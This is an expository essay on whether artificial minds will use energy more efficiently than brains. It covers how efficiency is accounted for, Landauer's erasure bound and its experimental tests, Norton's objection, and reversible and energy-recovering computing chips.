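# Energy Efficiency in Artificial and Biological Minds, and Whether Energy Limits Bind AI

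## The claim and the premises it needs

The energy efficiency of a mind is the amount of cognitive work it does per unit of energy. A mind here means any system that does cognitive work, such as answering questions or planning a journey, whether or not it has experiences. We can compare human and artificial minds because the energy in food and electricity can be measured in the same units. The comparison is relevant to electricity demand and chip design, and to a longer-range dispute about whether artificial minds will outcompete human ones or whether a lack of energy will hold them back.

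The strong claim in that dispute is that artificial minds will always manage energy better than living ones, giving them a lasting advantage over humans. The rival claim is that brains are so efficient, and computers so wasteful, that energy shortages will stop or limit artificial minds.

People rarely state the strong claim in full. A fairly close version appears in *Intelligence as Thermodynamics*, an undated post on a personal website. It concedes that an artificial general intelligence uses more total energy than one person, but argues that machines escape the limits of carbon chemistry because they need neither sleep nor a steady body temperature. Better-known statements are more modest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, quoted the head of OpenAI as saying that AI has "probably" caught up with people on the energy it takes to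 answer a question. That claim covers one measure in the present, while the word "always" extends such a claim to every future machine and every future brain. On the other side, Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy constraints make an artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond humans in nearly all cognitive work, highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures.

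### Units and terms

The unit of energy is the joule. Electricity bills use the watt-hour, which equals 3,600 joules. Power is energy per second, and one watt is one joule per second. People easily confuse energy with power, and some measures of AI efficiency make this more likely. *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, introduced a score that divides a system's average accuracy on a set of tasks by its average power draw. Two computers that both get 80 percent of answers right and draw 100 watts receive the same score, even if one takes a second per answer and the other takes ten. The slower computer uses 1,000 joules per answer, while the faster one uses 100.

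Energy is conserved, so a chip that takes in 100 joules of electricity gives out very nearly 100 joules of heat. The chip uses up free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work, given its surroundings. A bath of warm water holds plenty of energy, but in a room at the same temperature none of it can drive an engine. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, therefore separate the energy a system consumes from the heat it releases. The difference consists of changes in the system's internal energy, work it does on the outside world, and energy it stores for later. These items are close to zero for a chip over a long run, but not for a robot that is charging its battery.

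Computing also has a unit of work, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single arithmetic step on two numbers, such as one multiplication. A chip's efficiency is the number of FLOP it performs per joule. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, takes a trillion (10^12) FLOP per joule as a defensible figure for AI hardware in 2026. Manufacturers advertise higher peaks, but moving data, cooling the machines and leaving them partly idle all use energy. Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so a FLOP figure for a brain is only a rough equivalent. Sharma reports estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP per second, depending on which events in the nerve cells one counts.

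An AI model uses energy at two stages. Training sets the model's internal numbers once, and inference is each later use of the trained model. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that inference accounted for 60 to 70 percent of AI electricity use in 2024. Education is a loose human counterpart to training, so anyone comparing a person's energy use with a model's has to decide whether to include it.

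That decision is part of setting the accounting boundary, the choice of which energy uses to count for a mind or a task. Takahashi and Hayashi hold that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if this boundary is stated. The brain needs the rest of the body to function, so the figure for a human depends on whether the boundary includes the whole body or only the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual number for the brain, roughly 20 watts; Stiefel and Coggan use 12. According to Scientific American's *Why Do Computers Use So Much Energy?*, the brain uses about 10 to 20 percent of the calories a person consumes. If 20 watts is a fifth of the total, the whole body runs on about 100 watts, or a little over 2,000 kilocalories a day, which is an ordinary diet.

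A still wider boundary takes in all the power humanity uses, which Sharma puts at about 20 trillion watts. Shared among some 8.1 billion people, that is about 2,500 watts each, including heating, transport and farming. So a human mind uses 20, 100 or 2,500 watts, depending on what is counted. Computers also have overheads, but proportionally smaller ones. On Sharma's figures, a data centre typically takes in 1.2 to 1.5 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment.

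### Four meanings of "managing energy better"

The phrase "managing energy better" covers at least four different achievements, and arguments about artificial minds often slide from one to another.

One kind of energy efficiency is spending less energy per basic operation, such as a FLOP in a chip or a signal crossing between two nerve cells. This is the natural measure for an engineer comparing components, but it leaves out what the operations accomplish. For example, the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, cannot draft a letter. Yet according to Scientific American's article, it uses many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less energy per elementary operation than artificial computers.

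Using less energy per finished task is different from using less per operation, because the total also depends on how many operations the system needs and how often it fails and has to start again. A system must also capture and store energy. Animals do this by digesting food and laying down fat, while data centres depend on power stations, cables and batteries. A system may also control more energy in total, even if it uses that energy inefficiently.

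An invented example shows how these differ. Two machines, A and B, write equally good reports, and both run on solar panels with batteries.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 1 trillionth of a joule | 10 trillionths of a joule | A |
| Operations needed per report | 10^18 | 10^16 | B |
| Energy per finished report | 1,000,000 joules | 100,000 joules | B |
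| Share of sunlight that becomes usable electricity | 10% | 20% | B |
| Power under its control | 1,000,000 watts | 1,000 watts | A |
| Reports per day | 86,400 | 864 | A |

Machine A has more efficient chips, but Machine B's program needs only a hundredth of the operations per report, so B produces ten times as many reports per joule. Machine A still produces a hundred times as many reports overall because it has a thousand times the power.

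Sharma's formula for the computing that a civilisation can sustain makes the same separation in general terms:

C = f × P × η

Here P is the total power available, f is the share of it used for computing, η (eta) is the number of operations per joule, and C is the number of operations per second. A civilisation can raise C by building more efficient chips or more power stations, and doubling either η or P doubles C. Dividing C by the number of operations each task takes gives the number of tasks completed per second. If machine A performs 10,000 times as many operations per second as machine B but needs 100 times as many for each report, it produces reports 100 times as fast.

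Real systems show similar reversals. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five AI models on 220 professional tasks and measured the electricity each used. GLM 5.2 delivered the most value per task after deducting its running cost. Google's Gemma 4 31B delivered 56 percent of that value on 23 percent of the energy, or about 2.5 times as much value per joule. A firm with a fixed supply of electricity and plenty of work would therefore have reason to choose Gemma, unless it needed the best result on each task.

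### The argument, step by step

Written out, the reasoning from energy to a lasting advantage has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Physics leaves artificial hardware room to improve.
2. Artificial hardware uses, or will use, less energy than brains for the same cognitive work.
3. That lead is permanent.
4. Energy is what limits minds.
5. So artificial minds hold a lasting advantage.

Premises 2 and 3 together express what the claim means by "always". Premise 1 gives a reason to believe them, and premise 4 explains why a lead in efficiency matters.

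Today's chips use many orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's bound, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release, so it is easy to accept that physics leaves them room for improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader claim in a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He writes that the ultimate limits of hardware performance are "vastly higher" than those of biological computing, but he is referring to performance in general, not to energy.

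Even if chips became a thousand times more energy-efficient, they could still be less efficient than brains if brains already worked close to the physical limit. How far brains are from that limit is disputed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain spends about 500,000 times as much energy on its computation as thermodynamics requires at body temperature. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell objects that Yudkowsky misapplies the limit. He argues that each junction between nerve cells carries out an analog multiplication and addition, which requires orders of magnitude more energy than Yudkowsky's reasoning allows. On Cannell's view, machines have much less room to surpass the brain's efficiency.

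Premise 2 contains two claims. People can check with a meter whether artificial hardware *uses* less energy than brains, but the claim that it *will use* less is a forecast. On Sharma's estimate, the brain still uses less energy per operation, by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30 to 3,000 times. But premise 2 concerns finished work, and a system can use more energy on every operation and still use less on the whole task, as in the example of machine B. "The same cognitive work" is also hard to define. A model that drafts a contract in a minute has matched a lawyer only if the draft is as good, and there is no physical unit for the quality of a draft.

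The usual reason for expecting the lead to be permanent is that machines are easier to change. Kaj Sotala notes in a survey of the advantages digital minds might have that such a mind can move to more powerful hardware, while humans cannot drastically upgrade their brains. This is a good reason to expect machines to improve faster, but a weaker reason to expect the gap to last forever, since hardware improvement must slow as it nears physical limits and biological minds may also change. *Intelligence as Thermodynamics* dismisses the possibility of such biological change, arguing that no amount of bioengineering can change the chemical reactions on which living tissue depends. But bioengineers need not change the laws of chemistry to change which reactions a brain uses, or how many.

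Premise 4 is about binding constraints. A constraint is binding if relaxing it would raise output, while relaxing the other limits alone would not. Energy is the binding constraint for a data centre that has unused chips but no grid connection. If the data centre instead has a power station next door but no chips, energy is not binding, and a more efficient chip design would save money but would not increase computation. Sharma concludes that the present energy supply could support far more machine cognition than humanity uses, and that whether energy or hardware efficiency becomes the constraint over the coming decade depends on engineering choices nobody has made yet.

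Much of the best-known writing on the superiority of digital minds does not rely on premise 4. Bostrom's passage lists ten advantages, including speed, storage and ease of copying, but does not list energy efficiency separately. Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, bases his case on thousands of identical copies that can pool what each has learned, and on a learning procedure that scales better than any yet found for analog hardware. If Bostrom and Hinton are right, artificial minds could hold a lasting advantage even if they waste energy. The conclusion would then be true for reasons other than energy efficiency.

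*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes one form the advantage could take, a stronger moral claim on scarce resources. If the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the paper argues, that would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when resources are scarce. Each digital mind would then use 1/120 as much power as a human. How demanding that is depends on which human energy use is counted. Counting only the human body's 100 watts, each digital mind would have to run on about 0.8 watts. Counting the person's 2,500-watt share of all human energy use, each could use about 21 watts, slightly more than a human brain.

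### What the rival claim denies

Supporters of the rival claim deny premise 2. Stiefel and Coggan deny it specifically for semiconductor chips, and they do not dispute premise 1, since they do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle. Supporters of the rival claim accept premise 4, as their argument requires, because a shortage of energy can stop artificial minds only if energy is what limits them. Both camps therefore think efficiency decides the matter, though they disagree about whether artificial or biological minds are more efficient. Evidence that something else, such as the supply of chips, is the binding constraint would count against both positions.

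The claim that energy limits bind AI requires machines to be so much less efficient than brains that the energy supply runs out. Suppose a machine with the abilities of one person drew a thousand times the power of a brain, or 20,000 watts. At an assumed price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, which would not prevent anyone from building one. But eight billion such machines would draw 160 trillion watts, eight times all the power that humanity now uses.

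## The least energy needed to erase a bit

Premise 1 is that physics leaves artificial hardware room to improve. People usually measure that room by comparing hardware with Landauer's bound, the minimum average heat released by erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1). The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the bound in 1961 while trying to find the minimum power a computer needs. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall on average. Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system can be in. For W equally likely states, it equals k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

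### Deriving the bound

Any object with two stable positions can store a bit. Picture a small particle in a landscape with two valleys, or wells, and a barrier between them. The particle stands for 0 when it sits in the left well and for 1 when it sits in the right. To erase the bit, a machine must bring the particle to the left well whichever well it started in. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the cost from the entropy that the memory loses:

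1. Before the reset, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. After the reset, the bit is certainly 0. One state remains, and k ln 1 is zero, so the memory has lost k ln 2 of entropy.
3. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q/T is at least k ln 2, and Q is at least kT ln 2.

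At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, kT ln 2, is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, each erasure takes about 3 percent more energy. Erasing a terabyte at the 300-kelvin minimum would release about as much energy as it takes to lift a mosquito one millimetre.

The derivation assumes that the bit is random. If the bit is already known to be 0, there is no entropy to remove and no minimum energy for erasure. The derivation also assumes that the two wells are alike. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an experiment with unequal wells in which erasure took less work than kT ln 2. This is consistent with Landauer's principle because a particle that moves from a narrow well to a wide one gains entropy from the extra room, which offsets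 part of the entropy lost in erasing the bit.

Unreliable erasure also has a lower minimum energy. If the reset succeeds with probability p, the minimum is kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. A reset that fails one time in twenty needs at least 0.49 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect one.

### What the bound covers and what it leaves out

Landauer's bound applies to every logically irreversible operation, meaning one whose output doesn't determine its input. Erasure is the simplest case, but ordinary logic gates such as AND are also irreversible. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't determine which pair went in. The derivation doesn't depend on what the memory is made of, so the bound holds for transistors, magnets, proteins and nerve cells.

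Computing steps that lose no information have no such minimum energy, and reversible computing tries to exploit this. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers moved electric charge across a resistor without erasing known information. The transfer released much less energy than kT ln 2.

The bound leaves out most of what engineers must consider, including how long an erasure takes and the energy real machines constantly use to move data between memory and processor. It also does not guarantee that a bit will stay as written, because heat occasionally knocks the particle storing it over the barrier that holds it in place. In an experiment by Bérut and colleagues, a particle behind a barrier of just over 8 kT stayed in its well for about 3,000 seconds on average, compared with about ten seconds for a barrier of 2.2 kT. A useful memory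 therefore needs a barrier many times higher than the bound, although a machine that raises and lowers the barrier slowly can in principle recover the energy used to raise it.

### Why fast erasure costs more

Landauer and his early successors worked with equilibrium physics, which describes systems whose state does not change. But a running computer is never in equilibrium, and according to Scientific American's article on computers and energy, a newer field called stochastic thermodynamics supplied the missing tools. Researchers in that field track the heat and work of a small system along each of its random paths, however fast it is driven. They can therefore calculate the energy needed to erase a bit within a set time.

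For a particle in a thick fluid, the result is simple. Dragging the particle twice as fast takes twice the force over the same distance, and so releases twice the extra heat. If the erasure lasts a time τ (tau), the least average work is

W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ)

The constant B is roughly the time the particle takes to drift from one well to the other by random motion alone. An erasure lasting 100 times B uses about 0.01 kT more energy than the bound, while one lasting a tenth of B uses 10.7 kT, or 15 times the bound. Drifting time grows with the square of the distance, so halving the gap between the wells cuts B to a quarter. Smaller memories can therefore be erased faster with the same energy.

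*Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024), which studies a type of electronic memory, notes that the same 1/τ pattern appears in a broad range of models and experiments. At high speed, the minimum energy can rise above or fall below this pattern, depending on the device and the required final state. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) derives a minimum that climbs much more steeply than 1/τ when erasure is very fast. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer, 2020) found that B falls to a quarter for short erasures if the particle need not have settled by the end.

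Erasure may not have to be slow to use little energy. *Approaching the Landauer Bound without Slowing Down* (2024) analyses memories in which many quantum states share the same energy and act together. In these models, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit in a fixed time approaches kT ln 2 as the memory grows. The result is theoretical, and nobody has built a processor based on it. *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) draws the usual conclusion that practical computers need fast erasure and so generally use far more energy than the bound.

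### Laboratory tests

*Memory erasure in small systems* (2008) reported that Landauer's principle had not yet been tested experimentally. The heat from one erasure is too small to measure with a thermometer, so researchers tracked a particle's path and calculated the heat from the forces on it.

Bérut and colleagues published the first direct test of this limit in 2012. They held a glass bead, two micrometres across, in water with a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second, creating two wells. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser for a second to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead towards the 0 well, and then raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting. Longer erasures released less heat on average, and the fitted curve levelled off at 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.69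 kT. When they fixed the limit at exactly kT ln 2, the same data gave an extra heat of kT times B divided by the erasure time, with B about 8 seconds.

That test had weaknesses. The bead ended in the correct well in at most 95 percent of runs, so the team averaged only the successful ones. They also simulated the heat from moving the barrier, about a tenth of the bound, instead of measuring it.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, fixed the incomplete erasure and added a control. A camera tracked a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer applied voltages every 10 milliseconds to imitate the forces of two energy wells. The barrier between the wells was 13 kT high, enough to prevent stray jumps. Extrapolated to very slow erasures, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In the control, the team lowered and raised the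 barrier in the same way but never tilted the energy landscape, so the particle ended in either well at random. The work was then only 0.05 kT. This comparison is the best evidence that the work is needed to reduce two possible states to one, not to handle the particle.

Some individual runs in these experiments used less energy than kT ln 2, and a few even absorbed heat. This doesn't violate the bound, which applies to the average over many runs. But in Dago and Bellon's *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026), the average itself fell to 78 percent of the bound. Their memory was a cantilever, a tiny springy beam whose tip leaned left for 0 and right for 1. An electronic circuit created an energy well on each side and switched between the two slightly late, after the tip had passed the midpoint. Each late switch drew energy from the beam and cooled it. To switch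 late, however, the circuit had to store which well the tip had come from. Dago and Bellon conclude that the bound still holds once that hidden memory is included. With a very long delay, the measured work would drop to zero, and erasing the hidden bit would take exactly kT ln 2.

This depends on which energy use is counted. Takahashi and Hayashi make the related point that a machine with an endless supply of blank bits could store information using almost no energy, because the energy needed to prepare those bits was already spent outside the machine.

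Newer tests have erased bits faster. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a cantilever that swings about 1,090 times a second. They trained a neural network on a simulation to find low-energy ways to erase the bit, then ran its solutions on the real device. Slow erasures followed the 1/τ formula. When an erasure took less than about two milliseconds, the cantilever had no time to shed its heat, and the energy needed rose more slowly than the formula predicts. At those speeds the minimum starts from kT instead of kT ln 2, because halving the space of possible states without letting heat escape doubles the memory's temperature. The learned methods failed between one time in a thousand and one in a hundred at speeds where a simple method failed completely, but even that is too often for a computer.

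The most recent work uses something closer to a computer component than beads or beams. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a vortex, a tiny whirl of current, in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. They pushed it back and forth between two resting places and measured the work from its magnetic field. A full cycle used as little as four times the bound for that temperature. Their method drives the vortex continuously, so they could not perform a true erasure from a random start. They simulated one instead, which used about five times the bound at 150,000 cycles a second, and they estimate about ten times the bound at 250 million. If that estimate is right, fast erasure need not require thousands of times the minimum energy, though these figures exclude the energy used for refrigeration.

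### Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton has argued for years that nobody has proved Landauer's principle. In *Waiting for Landauer*, Norton (2011) disputes the first step of the usual derivation, which gives a random bit an entropy of k ln 2. He reasons that a particle whose position nobody knows is still in one well or the other, so our uncertainty about the data doesn't add to the memory's thermodynamic entropy. He also denies that erasure must compress the range of states the device can occupy.

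James Ladyman and three colleagues had offered a different kind of proof in 2007. If a machine could erase bits for less than kT ln 2, they argued, someone could use it to break the second law. An engine with a single gas molecule illustrates how:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of a box that holds one molecule, and record in a one-bit memory which half the molecule is in.
2. Let the molecule push the partition to the far end. If this happens slowly, it does kT ln 2 of work, using heat drawn from the surroundings.
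3. Erase the memory, so that the engine is ready to start again.

If step 3 required less work than kT ln 2, the engine would violate the second law of thermodynamics by turning heat from surroundings at a single temperature into work with no other effect.

Critics call this reasoning circular, because physicists often cite Landauer's principle to explain why such engines cannot break the second law, and someone defending the law cannot assume it. The circularity matters little for energy limits, because anyone who accepts the second law on other grounds can still use it to derive the bound.

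Norton's objection about fluctuations is more serious. Myrvold's *Shakin' All Over* (2020) explains that the 2007 proof assumes that certain processes, including the expansion of a one-molecule gas, can run with almost no waste. Norton replies that the random motion of molecules makes this impossible. A molecular process runs backwards as readily as forwards unless something drives it, and driving it creates entropy. According to ordinary statistical mechanics, a process must create k ln 20 of entropy, more than four times k ln 2, to make the finished state 20 times as likely as the starting state.

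Ladyman and Katie Robertson defended the proof against a further objection, that its rules permit a process that violates the second law. They answered that this process is not a "controlled operation" of the kind the proof allows. Norton (2013), in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended*, called that distinction irrelevant and repeated that fluctuations would disrupt the processes the proof needs. Myrvold then gave a proof that accounts for fluctuations and does not assume waste-free processes. Myrvold and Norton (2023), in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, agreed that their analyses of fluctuations are compatible.

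Landauer's principle is still disputed. In *Some Like It Hot*, a letter to the magazine Inference, the physicists Jordan and Manikandan defended it as a simple consequence of thermodynamics that matches experiment. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, argues that results of this kind either relabel ordinary thermodynamics or fail.

Bérut and colleagues knew where the bead started in every run, yet the average energy needed for erasure still approached kT ln 2, because their procedure did not use that knowledge. So the energy is needed because one fixed procedure must send both 0 and 1 to the same state, whether or not anyone knows the starting value. The experiments cannot settle the objection about fluctuations. Jun and colleagues deliberately left out the energy used by the camera, the computer and the lighting, which could include energy needed to drive the process. If Norton is right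 about that energy, the practical minimum is several times higher than kT ln 2, for cells as well as for chips.

### From erasures to arithmetic

AI engineers count floating-point operations (FLOP), so applying the bound to AI hardware requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give one in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers (16 bits) and outputs one (8 bits), so it loses about 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues add a little for intermediate steps and round the total to 10. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They put current hardware at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement.

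The ceiling is inversely proportional to the number of erasures, and 10 was a guess. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) give a more careful rule in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*. A calculation needs at least kT ln 2 of energy for each bit by which the information in its inputs exceeds the information in its outputs. A number can carry fewer bits of information than it takes up in storage. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, and in neural networks the exponent is fairly predictable. If each 8-bit number carried only 6 bits of information, an operation would lose 6 bits instead of 8.

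Real circuits raise the figure because they also discard intermediate results. Multiplying two 8-digit binary numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 AND gates. Each gate loses about 1.2 bits when its inputs are random, so a circuit that discards the inputs at every gate loses about 76 bits in this step. Adding up the results brings the total above 100.

The rule also applies to a whole calculation. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a typical task in AI, takes two billion operations, but only two million numbers go in and one million come out. At 8 bits per number, the whole calculation has to lose only 8 million bits, or 0.004 bits per operation. To get near that figure, a machine would have to carry out the intermediate steps reversibly.

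| Assumption | Cost per FLOP, in units of kT ln 2 | Most FLOP per joule at 300 K | Multiple of 10^13 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table multiplication, inputs and outputs only | 0.004 | 9 × 10^22 | 9 billion |
| 8-bit numbers that carry 6 bits of information | 6 | 6 × 10^19 | 6 million |
| Davidson and colleagues | 10 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 3.5 million |
| Inputs discarded at every gate | 100 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 350,000 |
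| The same, with each erasure at ten times the bound | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 35,000 |

The last row uses the tenfold overhead that Fridman and colleagues estimate for a fast vortex memory. Even with that overhead, hardware could improve 35,000-fold before reaching the limit. None of the rows includes the energy for moving data, which could greatly reduce the possible improvement. Davidson and colleagues also cite an estimate that present chip technology can improve only about 200-fold, so closing most of the gap to Landauer's bound would require a different kind of hardware.

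Premise 1 therefore holds by a wide margin, and it does not depend on the guess of 10 erasures. Landauer's bound gives neither machines nor brains a significant advantage, because kT ln 2 varies only with the temperature of the surroundings. A chip running at 80 °C faces a minimum about 14 percent higher than a brain at 37 °C, which is trivial beside the factors of thousands and millions in the table. Any lasting lead in efficiency would have to come from how closely each can approach the bound.

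## Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information, so a computer that lost none could in principle do better than every row of the table above. Landauer thought useful computers could not avoid losing information. A machine can save everything it would otherwise discard, but the record soon fills the memory, and erasing it releases as much heat as the erasures it replaced. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the record without losing information.

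### Bennett's construction

The method has three stages:

1. **Compute.** The machine runs the calculation and saves every intermediate result in blank memory.
2. **Copy.** It copies the answer into a separate blank area. This loses no information, because nothing was there to overwrite.
3. **Retrace.** It runs the first stage backwards, step by step, until the intermediate results are gone. Only the original input and the copied answer remain.

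The input and the program fully determine the record, so the third stage can remove it by reversing the steps that produced it.

A small circuit shows the method at work. Suppose a safe opens only if three keys, a, b and c, have all been turned, with 1 standing for a turned key. An ordinary AND gate cannot run backwards. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, describes one that can. It has three inputs, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Using the gate twice restores the original values. The circuit needs two cells of working memory, w1 and w2, and one for the output, all starting at 0. If all three keys are turned, the cells change as follows:

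| Step | w1 | w2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip w1 if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip w2 if w1 and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Flip the output if w2 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With steps 4 and 5, the machine erases nothing. If it stopped after step 3, it would have to erase w1 and w2 before each new run, which would add up to two million erasures over a million runs.

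The keys' values are still in memory at the end. A general-purpose reversible machine has to keep its input, because the input cannot always be worked out from the output. Here, seven of the eight possible key settings give an output of 0. Erasing the three input bits afterwards would cancel the saving. The method is therefore useful for long calculations, where intermediate results far outnumber inputs. The table multiplication in the last section, for example, uses a thousand operations per input number.

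### The price in memory and steps

Retracing roughly doubles the number of steps. Memory is the larger burden, because a calculation of n steps needs room for n records. Bennett reduced the memory needed by splitting the calculation into segments. After each segment, the machine clears the record and keeps only a snapshot of its memory, from which the next segment can start. If the original calculation uses s cells of memory, the reversible version needs about 2√(ns) extra cells. For a million steps and 100 cells, that is 20,000 extra cells instead of a million, but the machine performs every step four times, twice forwards and twice backwards.

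Splitting segments into smaller segments saves even more memory but takes even more time. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* calculates this tradeoff. For a calculation that uses S bits of memory and runs for 1,023 × S steps, a reversible version can manage with ten times the memory, but it takes about 58 times as many steps. If the machine may erase 15 × S bits, eight times the original memory is enough. An ordinary machine that lost one bit per step would erase 1,023 × S bits, so the version with some erasure still avoids more than 98 percent of the erasures.

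These overheads apply to converting an arbitrary program into a reversible one. Bennett notes that many calculations, including the step-by-step solution of differential equations, have reversible versions that need no extra time or memory.

### Why slower computing uses less energy

A reversible step has no minimum energy, but something must still push the machine forwards. Bennett's model was a chemical computer in which each step is a reaction that can go either way. With no push, the machine wanders back and forth and takes about n² moves to get through n steps. If each step releases a small energy ε, forward moves outnumber backward ones by a factor of e^(ε/kT), and the net speed is proportional to ε, so halving the energy per step halves the speed.

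Cells contain a machine of this kind. The enzyme RNA polymerase copies a gene from DNA into RNA, one chemical letter at a time, and the reaction can run in reverse. Bennett calculated that if the enzyme's raw materials were 10 percent more concentrated than at equilibrium, it would take 11 steps forward for every 10 back. Each net step would release about 0.1 kT, a seventh of Landauer's bound. The last step must release about an extra 3.4 kT to give a 95 percent chance of finding the machine in its final state. This allows for some of the fluctuations Norton worries about, and because the extra energy is released only once, it is negligible in a calculation of a million steps.

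Electronic circuits follow a similar rule. An ordinary chip writes a 1 by abruptly connecting a wire to the power supply. For a wire of capacitance C and a supply of voltage V, this wastes ½CV² as heat and stores another ½CV² on the wire, which the chip later wastes too. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually, then lowers it gradually so that the charge flows back to the supply. A ramp of duration t wastes about (RC/t) × CV², where R is the circuit's resistance. When t is 100 times RC, the loss is about 2 percent of the ½CV² wasted by an abrupt connection.

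Adiabatic circuits need reversible logic so that they can return charge to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, explains that charge can return only if the circuit un-computes the state that the charge represents. When such a chip discards a bit, it loses the whole switching energy. This is far more than Landauer's bound of kT ln 2, so the bound has little to do with why these circuits need reversible logic.

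Slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak a little current for as long as the power is on. Suppose a step lasting one nanosecond loses 100 units of energy to resistance and 1 to leakage. If the step takes ten nanoseconds, it loses 10 units to each, or 20 in total. At 100 nanoseconds the total is back to 101, nearly all of it leakage. If a step of duration t loses A/t to resistance and L × t to leakage, the total is lowest when t = √(A/L). Getting below that minimum requires transistors that leak less.

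Errors also limit how little energy a computation can use. In Bennett's example, a copying enzyme that makes one mistake in 10,000 when driven hard makes about one in 1,000 when driven at 0.1 kT per step, because it moves back and forth many times for each letter of progress and each move risks an error. Driven at 0.0001 kT, it would produce almost pure nonsense. Correcting a random error erases information, and retracing the computation cannot avoid that erasure. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong, the machine has to remove at least 0.011 bits of randomness per step, which releases about 0.008 kT of heat.

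So the minimum energy for a calculation depends on its deadline. Allowing more time lowers the minimum until the added energy lost to leakage or spent on error correction outweighs the savings.

### What energy-recovering chips have shown

In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic to cut chips' energy use. About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips with ordinary transistors, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). Nearly as much power flows into such a chip as into a conventional one, so the saving depends on a power supply that can recover the energy and reuse it. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites measurements showing that one family of adiabatic circuits used about a fifth of the usual energy.

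Michael Frank worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and is now a scientist at Vaire Computing, a London start-up. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. The power supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum.

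Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by a recovery factor, the energy used in the logic divided by the energy lost as heat in each cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and a factor of R means a saving of 1 − 1/R. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives Ice River's factor as 1.41 for an adder circuit, a saving of 29 percent, which is in line with the figure from Science News. For a bank of capacitors, which computes nothing, the factor was 1.77, a saving of 44 percent. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, and Kahn (2025) reported in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* that the company was already speaking of a 50 percent saving in May 2025.

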